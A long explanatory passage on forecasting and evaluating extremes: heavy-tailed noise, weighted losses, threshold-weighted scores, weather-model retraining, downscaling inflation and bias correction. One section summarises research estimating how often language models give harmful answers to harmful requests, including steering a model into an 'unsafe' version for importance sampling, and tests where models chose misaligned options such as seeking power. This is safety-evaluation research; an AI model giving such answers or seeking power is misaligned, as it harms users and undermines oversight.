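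One approach is to start from heavy-tailed noise, and *Adapting Noise to Data* (2025) lists diffusion models that do this with Student's t or related distributions. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) finds that with heavy-tailed noise, the model's starting point matches the data much faster, but errors in the trained network build up over the steps that remove the noise. With limited data, these errors can outweigh the gain. *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2026) instead uses a second generative model to learn the distribution from which noise removal starts. Most earlier heavy-tailed models of the same type as this second model have been tested only on small artificial problems.

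Engelke and colleagues describe another approach that uses the generalized Pareto distribution directly. Developers fit a tail curve to each variable separately, convert all the variables to a common scale, train the generator on that scale and convert its output back. Each variable then has a suitable tail, but the model may still misestimate joint extremes, such as heavy rain in two valleys on the same day.

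### The worst answer among millions

Developers of language models face a problem like the dam builder's. They may test a model on 1,000 queries before releasing it to users who will send billions. If none of the 1,000 answers is harmful, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 harmful answers per million queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use.

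An average failure rate also doesn't show how the risk varies between queries. Language models usually choose their answers partly at random, so each query has its own probability of producing a failure. Suppose one query in 100,000 makes the model fail half the time and the others never do. The average failure rate is 1 in 200,000, which sounds safe, and a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none of the dangerous ones.

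Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the formula for the worst of n queries. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose failure probability is at most τ. The worst query is at or below τ only if all n of them are, and for independent queries that has probability F(τ) multiplied by itself n times. Therefore:

chance that the worst of n queries is above τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

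In the example, F is 0.99999 for a τ of 40%. The chance of at least one query above that level is 1% over 1,000 queries, 63% over 100,000 and more than 99.99% over a million.

The formula requires F at levels that the test queries may not have reached. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate it by extrapolation. They measure the failure probability p of each test query and convert it into a score, −log(−log p), which has no upper limit. They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. In the tail, these points should fall close to a straight line, which they extend to rarer queries. A straight line on this plot means that the scores have a generalized Pareto tail with a shape of zero.

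Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, or to 0.75 times its size. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.75 again, giving 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27. The forecast failure probability of the riskiest query is therefore 0.6% in 10,000 queries, 2% in 100,000 and 5% in a million.

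Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models and their base versions, using queries that asked for harmful instructions on 19 subjects. Another language model wrote 100,000 queries for each subject. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests they defined failure as giving one specific harmful answer, because they could calculate its probability without sampling thousands of answers.

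The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting 90,000 queries from 900. Across all settings the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. Many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. The bell curve is fitted mostly to ordinary queries, so it has the same weakness as the normal curve fitted to the heavy-tailed river.

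A smaller test, closer to real use, sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would pass 50%. In a third experiment, models with different standing instructions answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power. The forecast of the highest probability of choosing that option was wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method.

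### Measuring very small failure rates

The extrapolation requires each test query's failure probability, and measuring a small probability by sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models trained to refuse them, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

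Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing so many answers. They alter the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, and sample from that version. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 times, the unsafe version gives them once in 10, and every harmful answer has the same weight, which is then 0.001. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version are harmful, so their total weight is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would most likely be no harmful answers.

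In their tests, this method matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights. An automatic judge decides which answers are harmful, so the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimates. The tests covered single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a different method, which estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of intermediate levels. If each of six levels has a 1-in-10 chance once the previous one has been reached, the event has a chance of one in a million, and no single step requires estimating a tiny probability.

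Angell and colleagues then applied the formula for the worst of n queries. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so a measurement for one wording is a poor guide to the risk from other wordings users might choose. They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the worst case among the rest. The predictions closely matched the results, but this was an easier test than a real release, because the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups. The formula doesn't extrapolate by itself. If all the test queries are below τ, the observed F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance of exceeding τ is zero for any n, so forecasts beyond the test set still need a fitted tail.

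### When the extrapolation fails

All these methods assume that the tail keeps the same form beyond the data. A shape estimated from ten scores would have a standard error of about 0.3, and Jones and colleagues instead assume that the shape is zero. Their line will be too low for very rare queries if the true shape is positive, and too high if it is negative. In the rain example, assuming a shape of 0 when it is really 0.3 gives 103 mm instead of 180 mm for the 1-in-10,000 day.

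The data must also include every kind of event that matters. Suppose ordinary storms follow the rain example with a shape of zero, but on one day in 5,000 the remains of a hurricane arrive, bringing 50 mm plus an exponentially distributed excess that averages 40 mm. Ten years of records have a 48% chance of containing no such day. A curve fitted to such a record would match it closely but put the 1-in-100,000 day at 126 mm, when the true value is about 170 mm.

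Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on real users' messages that had been marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen for its large error. They also prove that random noise in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, so noise is unlikely to explain these errors. Either the tails were heavier than the method assumes or the test sets lacked some of the riskiest kinds of message.

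A better forecasting formula can't recover information missing from the test queries, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the models instead. They fine-tuned each model with the forecast error as the loss, while blocking any change that would make an individual query riskier. The squared forecast error on new cases fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for an agent that had to avoid traps in a simple grid world. A gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic messages.

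Conditions can also change after the data end. Pasche and Engelke calculated a 100-year level for the Aare from the years 1930 to 1958. The river should rarely exceed that level, but it has done so several times since 1999. The Swiss authorities found a break in the 1990s without a clear cause. The network handled the change better because its inputs, recent rain and flow, changed too. It would still fail if the same rain and flow began to produce larger floods.

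Jones and colleagues assumed that queries after release would resemble those in the test, and didn't study what happens when users find new uses for a model or attackers adapt to it. They suggest continuing to measure the highest failure probabilities after release, so that developers can update the forecast as queries change.

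## Does giving extremes more weight in training help?

Giving extremes more weight in training usually improves forecasts of them but makes other forecasts worse, by an amount that depends on where the weight enters the loss. Multiplying the error on every flood day by ten changes what even an ideal model predicts. Other losses emphasise high levels without changing the ideal model's prediction.

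### What weighting does to the ideal prediction

Suppose a developer multiplies each squared error by a weight w, which is 10 if the river passed the flood line that day and 1 if it didn't. For one morning, the average loss of a prediction x is E[w(Y − x)²]. Its slope is −2E[w(Y − x)], which is zero when:

x = E[wY] / E[w]

The best prediction is now a weighted mean, in which each possible outcome's probability is multiplied by its weight. On the morning when the ideal model predicts 5.00 m, the river has a 29% chance of flooding. Its level averages 5.71 m if it floods and 4.71 m if it doesn't. Giving floods ten times the weight raises the mean to 5.51 m, so the model predicts a flood that probably won't happen.

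| Ideal prediction | Chance of a flood | Prediction with floods weighted tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 m | 0.005% | 3.00 m |
| 4.00 m | 1.3% | 4.17 m |
| 4.50 m | 8% | 4.97 m |
| 5.00 m | 29% | 5.51 m |
| 6.00 m | 87% | 6.13 m |

Over 10,000 days, the weighted model predicts a flood on about 128 days and is right on 43 of them, while the ideal model predicts a flood on 18 days and is right on 12. If a town puts up its barriers only when a flood is predicted, its total cost is equivalent to 70 floods with the weighted model and 90 with the ideal model. The town could reduce this to 65 by putting up the barriers whenever the ideal model predicts at least 4.56 m. The weight of ten in effect makes the model predict a flood when the chance of one exceeds about 18%. A hospital that should act at 1% would need a different weight, and the weighted model's prediction is no longer the river's expected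 level.

Including each flood day ten times in the training data has the same effect as giving it ten times the weight, and so does deleting nine in ten of the other days. The limiting case is a model trained only on flood days. That model would predict 5.47 m on an average morning, when the river will almost certainly be near 3 m.

Gneiting proves the general rule that if a score is lowest at some summary of the distribution, weighting the score by the outcome moves the optimum to the same summary of a reweighted distribution. This also explains why the "optimist" did well in his simulation. When the score is the error divided by the forecast, the best forecast is the median of a distribution in which each outcome's probability has been multiplied by the outcome's size.

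Probability forecasts shift in the same way. If floods are weighted tenfold, a model trained on a proper score would give an 80% chance of a flood when the true chance is 29%, and 9% when it is 1%. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) tested a scheme of this kind that Hess and Boers had proposed for rainfall, in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-processing Models*. They forecast wind speeds two days ahead at 124 UK stations and weighted the CRPS according to the observed wind speed. On days when a station's wind was in its top tenth, the CRPS was 26% better than with ordinary training. But over all days, the Brier score for whether the wind would reach that level was 18% worse, because the model predicted strong winds far too often.

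A weight that depends only on the inputs does not cause this shift. If the developer gives extra weight to every day with heavy rain upstream, whether or not the river then flooded, all outcomes that were possible on a given morning get the same weight. The weight therefore cancels in E[wY] / E[w], and the conditional mean remains the target.

### Imbalanced regression

Machine learning researchers study these methods under the name imbalanced regression, which means predicting a number when some of its values are rare in the data. They give the rare cases more weight, copy them, generate synthetic variations of them, or delete common cases.

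Yang, Zha and colleagues (2021), in *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, trained networks to estimate people's ages from photographs. In one of their datasets, some ages had over 300 training images and others had one. A network also learns about 42-year-olds from photographs of 41-year-olds, which simple inverse-frequency weights don't take into account, so the researchers smoothed the counts across neighbouring ages before calculating the weights. They smoothed the network's internal features in a similar way. For ages with fewer than 20 training images, the average error fell from 13.7 to 10.8 years. For ages with more than 100, it rose from 6.6 to 7.0.

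The test set contained the different ages in equal numbers. *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) states the assumption behind this, which is that the model should learn the distribution outcomes would have, given the inputs, if every outcome value were equally common. That is sensible for photographs if old faces are scarce only because of how the images were collected. It makes less sense for floods, which are rare on the river itself and will be just as rare when the town uses the model.

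In the river example, the balanced target is far from the conditional mean. On the morning when the ideal model predicts 5.00 m, a balanced model predicts 6.13 m, because the ideal model predicts 5.00 m on average when the river reaches 6.13 m. Balancing removes the bias given the outcome, but it has the drawback described earlier for any such correction. The average squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.56, and the model predicts a flood on about 310 days in 10,000.

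Ren and colleagues reach the balanced target by changing the loss instead of weighting cases. The network predicts as if all values were equally common. During training, the loss multiplies the bell curve around that prediction by the real frequencies in the data, rescales it, and compares the result with the outcome. After training, users take the network's output directly. With unlimited data, weighting each case by the inverse of its frequency would give the same answer. In a simulated straight-line example, though, the weighted fit drifted further from the true line as the training data became more lopsided, while the fit with the changed loss stayed close to it.

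Two large comparisons found gains, but neither found a method that was best in every case. In *Resampling strategies for imbalanced regression*, Avelino, Cavalcanti and Cruz (2025) found that resampling helped the vast majority of models, and that the best method depended on the dataset, the model and the metric. Some of this gain comes from the scoring, because one of their two main metrics, the squared error-relevance area, gives rare values more weight. Wibbeke, Rohjans and Rauh (2025) point out in *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* that this metric is mathematically a weighted squared error. Models that predict a weighted mean will therefore tend to do well on it.

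Wibbeke and colleagues measured the error separately for rare and common outcomes on 10 synthetic and 42 real datasets. Most methods of giving rare outcomes more weight improved the predictions for those outcomes and worsened them for common ones, and larger improvements came with larger losses. The datasets differed too much for the researchers to say reliably which method was best. Neural networks did better when rare cases were added and no common ones were removed, while random forests mostly did better when common cases were removed too. Because the test groups cases by their actual outcomes, even an ideal model would have its largest errors on the rarest outcomes, so the test can't show how much of the original error was avoidable.

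They also found that averaging a weighted model with an ordinary one keeps a reasonable part of the gain and reduces the loss. In the river example, this is because a prediction halfway between 5.00 m and 5.51 m has half the shift but only a quarter of the added squared error. However, that prediction is 5.26 m, which is below the flood line again.

### Weighting levels instead of outcomes

Developers can emphasise extremes without moving the target if the weight depends on the level and not on what happened. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) does this for single numbers by splitting the squared error into parts, each of which is still lowest at the conditional mean. On the river, the part for levels above a threshold t can be the Bregman function built from the square of the amount above t:

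| Prediction x | Outcome y | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| above t | above t | (x − y)² |
| below t | above t | (y − t)² |
| above t | below t | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) |
| below t | below t | 0 |

With t at the flood line, the penalty is 0.45 for predicting 5 m when the river reaches 6 m, and 0.89 for predicting 6 m when it reaches 5 m. The larger penalty for false alarms offsets the incentive to predict high. If a developer weights this part of the squared error ten times as heavily as the rest, the best prediction on the 29% morning is still 5.00 m. The change therefore doesn't improve an ideal model, but it may improve an imperfect one, because training now concentrates on the days when the river might run high.

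The threshold-weighted CRPS applies the same idea to whole distributions. The ordinary CRPS adds up the squared gap between forecast and outcome over all levels, and this version starts at a threshold τ:

∫ from τ to ∞ of (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

With the earlier ensemble of river levels at 4, 5 and 6 m and a threshold of 5 m, the score is 0.44 m if the real river reaches 6 m and 0.11 m if it stays at 4 m. The second score is above zero because the ensemble gave some probability to levels above the threshold that the river didn't reach. Scoring quiet days as well as extreme ones keeps the score proper. Because the score ignores the shape of the forecast below the threshold, developers often add it to the ordinary CRPS, which covers the whole range.

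If the model can represent the true distribution, adding this score changes nothing in the long run, because the true distribution minimizes both scores. There is a trade-off when the model can't, as in the earlier example, where the developer fitted a normal curve to the river's heavy-tailed surprises. Fitting the curve only to levels at least 1.2 m above the prediction gives a standard deviation of about 0.63 m, compared with 0.43 m using the ordinary CRPS.

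| River above the prediction by at least | True chance | Ordinary CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 9.1% | 8.3% | 17% |
| 1.2 m | 2.0% | 0.28% | 2.8% |

The normal curve has one width, which can suit the middle or the tail but not both.

The UK wind data show the same pattern. Wessel and colleagues trained simple formulas on the threshold-weighted CRPS alone, with the threshold at each station's 80th or 90th percentile. The score for winds above the threshold improved by about 0.8% and 1.3% on average. With the higher threshold, the ordinary CRPS got worse by 3.6% or 2.9%, depending on the distribution family. For one of the two families, training on the ordinary CRPS plus the threshold-weighted one, with a weight of 20 on the latter, gave nearly the same improvement in the tail and roughly halved the worsening in the ordinary CRPS, to 1.6%.

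These gains are small and require a lot of data. Training on single stations brought little benefit, and the models improved consistently only when the researchers pooled data from many stations. All the models did worse near the 99th percentile, where there are few observations to learn from.

Flexible models may avoid most of the trade-off between forecasting extremes well and forecasting ordinary conditions well. Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, forecast winter winds in the Netherlands two days ahead. They used a weight that rises smoothly with wind speed instead of jumping at a threshold, and tuned its position, steepness and minimum. Linear models still forecast ordinary winds worse when their forecasts of extremes improved. The best convolutional networks, which take a map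 of forecast winds around each station as input, improved on extremes without significant losses elsewhere. The choice of distribution family made no significant difference, and each model needed its own weighting.

### Penalizing a miscalibrated tail

A threshold-weighted score measures both how informative and how well calibrated a forecast is, so the forecast with the best score can still have a miscalibrated tail. In the study of three kinds of model described earlier, Wessel and colleagues also penalized tail miscalibration directly, including errors in both the chance and the size of winds above 12.5 m/s.

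The penalty starts from the cases in which the wind passed the threshold. For each case, the method finds where the actual wind falls, on a scale from 0 to 1, within the part of the forecast distribution above the threshold. If the forecasts get the sizes of the exceedances right, these positions are evenly spread. The method sorts the positions and multiplies each by the ratio of actual exceedances to the number the forecasts implied. The penalty is the average gap between the results and evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. If the forecasts implied 50 exceedances and 100 happened, the ratio is 2, and the penalty is about 0.5 even when the sizes are right.

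Both factors are necessary, because penalizing only the sizes made the forecasts much worse on every other measure. The full penalty is zero for the true distribution, so a model that can represent that distribution would still learn it.

More flexible models hadn't fixed the tail calibration, and their results also depended on chance. The researchers trained the generative model and the network that outputs a distribution's parameters 100 times each from different random starting points. The copies had almost the same CRPS but very different tail calibration. Some of the copies that output parameters were reasonably good for strong winds and others were badly off, which the CRPS alone would not have revealed. Adding either the penalty or the threshold-weighted CRPS made the copies much more alike.

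The table gives the average change against training on the CRPS alone, with the added term multiplied by 5.

| Model | Added term | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.77% worse |
| Simple formula | threshold-weighted CRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.09% worse |
| Network with parameters | tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.12% worse |
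| Network with parameters | threshold-weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.11% worse |
| Generative model | tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 0.98% worse |
| Generative model | threshold-weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% worse |

The 187% figure exaggerates the harm, because the simple formula was already well calibrated overall. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration declined. Even so, the threshold-weighted CRPS looks like the better choice in this experiment. It removed nearly half of the tail miscalibration from all three models with almost no loss of overall accuracy. The penalty removed more for two of the models but reduced overall accuracy more each time. The researchers did not have the data to study rarer winds.

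### Keeping the strength of a weather map

None of these losses deals with the blurring of weather maps, which comes from the double penalty for a misplaced storm. Subich and colleagues changed the squared error itself, using the same split of each map into waves as before. At one wavelength, let a be the strength of the forecast waves, b the strength of the real ones and ρ the correlation between them. The squared error is:

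a² + b² − 2abρ = (a − b)² + 2ab(1 − ρ)

The term (a − b)² is the error in strength. The other term is the error from waves in the wrong place, and because it contains a, a model can reduce it by making its waves weaker. The new loss replaces ab with whichever is larger, a² or b²:

(a − b)² + 2 × max(a², b²) × (1 − ρ)

Weakening the forecast no longer reduces the placement error. For waves that the model can barely predict, with ρ = 0.3 and a real strength of 1, the two losses have very different minimums:

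| Strength of the forecast | Squared error | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.89 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1.3 | 1.91 | 2.46 |

Subich and colleagues continued training the existing GraphCast model with the new loss, starting with single 6-hour steps and ending with 12 steps in a row. This took about 26 GPU-days, while similar models need about a GPU-year to train from scratch. As a check, they ran the same extra training with ordinary squared error and with absolute error, and both versions stayed blurred.

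They summarize the gain in detail as an effective resolution, the shortest wavelength at which the forecast is still realistic. It was about 1,250 km for five-day forecasts before the change and 160 km for longer forecasts after it. The two figures measure different faults, because the original model's limit is where its waves have lost a quarter of their energy, while the new model's is where its waves have too much.

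The original GraphCast made tropical cyclones too weak, increasingly so at longer range. The retrained model kept them about as strong as in the weather analyses it learned from, although those analyses also understate cyclones compared with direct observations. It forecast the storms' positions equally accurately. Its forecasts of strong surface winds at North American weather stations were also more realistic. Temperature extremes were already realistic, and rainfall forecasts got slightly worse at short range, probably because rain is patchy and never negative, which makes it hard to represent as a sum of waves.

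The retrained model outputs one plausible state of the weather instead of a conditional mean, so its extremes appear at full strength whether or not the model has any skill in placing them. The river forecast stretched to the river's full natural range is similar. It predicts a flood on 100 days in 10,000, which is the correct number, but floods occur on only 38 of those days. Where forecast waves have a correlation of 0.3 with the real ones, a real feature is on average 0.3 times as strong as the forecast one.

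Users who need a probability still need many such forecasts. Subich and colleagues made a rough ensemble from nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart. For most variables, its CRPS was better than that of an ensemble made the same way with the original GraphCast, while the error of the ensemble's average hardly changed.

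## Can predictions be corrected after training?

A developer can correct a trained model's predictions without retraining it, using only a record of past predictions and outcomes. Such corrections can remove the extra compression that a faulty model adds, or turn a single number into a probability distribution. They can't make the model more skillful, because two days with the same model output get the same corrected forecast.

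### Stretching predictions to the natural range

The simplest correction multiplies each prediction's distance from the average by a constant, so that the predictions vary as widely as the outcomes. For the ideal river model, the constant is 1.25. The stretched forecast passes the flood line as often as the river does, but its average squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.40, and its high forecasts are too high on average. When the stretched forecast is 6 m, the ideal model's prediction is 5.4 m, which is also the river's average level on those days.

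If the town puts up its barriers whenever the stretched forecast passes the flood line, it is ready for 38 floods and has 62 false alarms. Its total cost is equivalent to 72 floods, against 90 if it waits for the ideal prediction to pass the line. Acting when the stretched forecast reaches 4.95 m would reduce the cost to 65 floods, the same as with the 4.56 m trigger on the ideal prediction, because both triggers pick out the same days. A business for which protection costs half the damage would pay the equivalent of 112 floods if it acted whenever the stretched forecast passed the flood line, against 100 if it never protected itself.

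### The dispute over inflation

Climate scientists call this stretching "inflation". They have used it in statistical downscaling, which estimates local weather from a coarse climate model's output. The estimates vary less than the real local weather because large-scale weather only partly determines the weather in a single valley. The *Working Group I* report from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, describes inflation and adding random noise as two ways to restore the missing variation.

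*On the Use of "Inflation" in Statistical Downscaling* (von Storch, 1999) argues that inflation is a mistake. Multiplying the estimates treats all local variation as if the large-scale weather had caused it. It also raises the average squared error, as in the river example.

Von Storch recommended adding noise instead. On the river, that means adding a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.6 m to each ideal prediction. The resulting predictions have the river's full spread, but they forecast particular days less accurately than the stretched ones, with an average squared error of 0.72. They are useful for tasks such as testing a reservoir against 50 years of plausible weather, where an engineer needs the right number and pattern of extremes but doesn't need each simulated day to match a real one.

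The difference matters most when a simulation covers several places. *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling* (Maraun, 2013) shows this for quantile mapping, a common correction that replaces each simulated value with the observed value of the same rank. Maraun mapped daily rainfall from one 25 km grid box of a regional climate model onto the records of 20 rain gauges in the Harz Mountains in Germany. Each gauge's corrected series then had exactly the right distribution. But the same simulated value determined the rain at all 20 gauges, so heavy rain fell on all of them at once. The heaviest rainfall averaged over the gauges was roughly 30% too high, and too many days were dry everywhere. A flood model that used these series could heavily overestimate the risk in small valleys.

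A simplified example shows where the excess comes from. Suppose 20 gauges each have a standard deviation of 1 and each correlate 0.8 with the large-scale weather, while their local variations are independent. The local variations mostly cancel in the average, which has a standard deviation of √(0.64 + 0.36/20), or 0.81. With inflation, the 20 series are copies of one another, so their average has a standard deviation of 1 and its departures are 23% too large. Adding independent noise at each gauge instead would give the correct 0.81. Real local weather is partly shared between neighbouring gauges, so modellers need noise with a realistic pattern in space and time.

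Inflation also distorts trends. If snowfall in the mountains slowly raises both the ideal prediction and the river level by 0.40 m, the stretched forecast rises by 0.50 m. At one Harz gauge, quantile mapping amplified the largest simulated winter rainfalls by about 80% and smaller ones by about 30%. The largest rainfalls came early in the period, so the mapping made the decline in heavy winter rain look steeper.

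Bürger defended inflation in a published comment, arguing that local trends can differ from large-scale ones, for example in mountains, and that inflation doesn't affect trends. Maraun answered in *Reply to "Comment on 'Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling'"* (2014) that a regression can already represent a local trend through its own slope, if the large-scale weather determines that trend. Inflation then enlarges a correct trend by a factor that depends only on how much variance the regression left unexplained.

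The reply also tests whether inflation helps predict extremes, using 100,000 simulated cases. The table shows scores for predicting whether an outcome would be in the top 5% of outcomes. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that always gives the long-run frequency scores 0.

| Correlation between predictor and outcome | Ordinary prediction | Inflated prediction | Probability from the full distribution |
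|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.61 | 0.07 |

Inflation catches more of the extremes but, as its critics say, adds so many false alarms that its score is lower in every row. Anyone who has the regression can use the size of its errors to calculate a probability that scores better than either single number.

### When stretching is right

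Stretching improves a forecast if the model compresses more than its skill requires. The earlier river model does this, since it outputs only 80% of each departure. The right multiplier for it is 1.25, the slope of outcomes on its predictions. A multiplier of 1.56 would match the river's spread but make the predictions too extreme. Developers should therefore take the multiplier from the slope, not from a comparison of spreads.

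According to Maraun, quantile mapping is also reasonable when the simulation and the observations describe areas of similar size, because it then corrects a fault in the model and doesn't have to supply local variation that the model never represented. Missing local variation may be a smaller problem for temperature, which varies more smoothly from place to place than rain does.

A stronger stretch can be appropriate when researchers use predictions in place of outcomes they cannot observe. The table shows the results of applying three multipliers to the ideal river model.

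| Multiplier | Average squared error | River's average when the forecast is 6 m | Forecast's average when the river is at 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 6.00 m | 4.92 m |
| 1.25 | 0.40 | 5.40 m | 5.40 m |
| 1.56 | 0.56 | 4.92 m | 6.00 m |

The method in the last row removes the bias given the outcome. It is the wrong choice for a town deciding about barriers, but it can be appropriate for comparing groups.

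### Poverty maps

Economists use satellite images to estimate the wealth of African villages because surveys are expensive and rare. If a model's predictions move by only 0.79 points for each point of true wealth, an aid project that raises villages' wealth by 10 points on a 100-point index will appear to raise it by only 7.9 points.

*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) studied this problem with about 69,000 survey locations of 20 to 30 households each. Its neural network explained about 75% of the variance in wealth, and the slope of predictions on outcomes was 0.79. An ideal model that explains 75% would have a slope of 0.75, so nearly all of this compression is unavoidable.

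Their linear correction fits a line to held-out cases, prediction = k × true wealth + m, and then reverses it:

corrected prediction = (prediction − m) / k

With k = 0.79, the correction moves a village predicted to be 10 points above average to 12.7 points above. It makes predictions for individual villages less accurate because it enlarges their errors, but these errors largely cancel when averaged over a large group. In simulations with known effects and a model that explained about half the variance, the uncorrected predictions recovered 54% of the true effect on average, compared with 101% for the corrected ones.

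The other correction uses Tweedie's formula, which estimates a hidden value from a noisy reading:

estimate = reading + σ² × (slope of the logarithm of the readings' density)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. If lower readings are more common than higher ones, a given reading is more likely to be a lower value plus positive noise than a higher value plus negative noise, so the slope is negative and the estimate is lower than the reading. Pettersson and colleagues treat the prediction as a noisy reading of k times the true wealth, apply the formula and divide by k.

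For the ideal river model, k is 0.64 and σ² is 0.23. The formula lowers a prediction of 5.00 m to 4.28 m, and dividing the lowered value's difference from the average by 0.64 returns it to exactly 5.00 m. The prediction ends up unchanged because the full formula estimates the average outcome for a given prediction, which an ideal model already gives.

In their experiments, Pettersson and colleagues set k to 1, which removes the division. The printed formula should then pull predictions inward, and it leaves the group averages unchanged if the density is fitted separately to each group. Yet they report that the gaps between groups widened towards their true size. This is consistent with a correction that pushes predictions outward, so the results are better evidence for outward corrections in general than for the formula as printed.

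In the reported results, the Tweedie estimates recovered 99.5% of the true effect in simulations. For the average wealth of local regions, the slope of predictions on surveyed values rose from 0.83 to 0.90, and the average error fell from 2.67 to 2.39 points. Among regions with at least 100 survey locations, the slope reached 0.99.

The researchers also compared places with and without aid projects, for 29 combinations of funder and sector. These gaps partly reflect where funders choose to work, so the test was only whether predictions reproduce the gaps in the survey data. The average error in the gaps fell from 0.69 points to 0.57 with the Tweedie correction. The paper's measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.958 to 0.998, so even the uncorrected gaps were only about 4% too small, far less than a slope of 0.79 suggests. One likely reason is that satellite images show much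 of what distinguishes the two groups, such as cities and roads. An ideal model shrinks only the part of a gap that its inputs don't reveal.

Both corrections assume that the model's errors are unrelated to the aid. If a project gave villages new metal roofs that look like wealth from above, the corrected effect would be too large. The linear correction also assumes that the compression follows a straight line. The Tweedie correction did worse in small regions, and it overcorrected if the network had overfitted and the researchers estimated the noise from held-out data. Researchers who can afford new surveys in the study area can measure the model's average error there and subtract it. With new surveys for 10% of the locations, this method did worse than the Tweedie correction, but it did better with larger samples.

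*Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) gives similar advice about noisy estimates of how much individual schools raise test scores. Pulling each estimate towards the average improves decisions about individual schools, such as which ones to reform. Researchers who want to know how much schools differ should estimate that spread directly. Across 86 elementary schools in North Carolina, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052. Subtracting the noise variance gives a true spread of about 0.109. The raw estimates overstate the true spread, and estimates pulled towards the average would understate it, at about 0.099.

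### Brain age

Researchers who study brain ageing predict people's ages from brain scans and treat a prediction above someone's actual age as a possible sign of poor health. The predictions tend to be too low for older people and too high for younger people. Most researchers correct this after training, but Lee and Chen build the correction into training. They split the training cases into people younger and older than average, and require each group's average prediction to equal its average age.

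They tested this on scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, training on 500 people aged 45 to 82 and testing on 500 others. With kernel ridge regression, the shortfall in the slope of predictions on ages fell from 0.67 to 0.07, but the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) rose from 6.1 to 10.8 years.

Lee and Chen consider the increase in error acceptable given the smaller bias at the extremes, but it makes the model much worse at predicting an individual's age. If the original compression was the unavoidable kind, the model explained about a third of the variance, and giving everyone the average age would produce an error of about 7.5 years. The constrained model's error is larger. In general, completely removing the bias given the outcome produces an average squared error of (1 − R²)/R² times the variance of the outcome, where R² is the share of the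 variance explained. Whenever the model explains less than half the variance, the corrected predictions are therefore less accurate than predicting the average for everyone. For the scans, the formula gives an error of about 10.7 years, close to what Lee and Chen found.

### From a single number to a distribution

A developer can avoid choosing between these multipliers by using past cases to estimate the distribution of outcomes for each prediction. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2022) does this with isotonic distributional regression. The method's only assumption about the predictions is that a higher one never makes the outcome less likely to exceed any given level.

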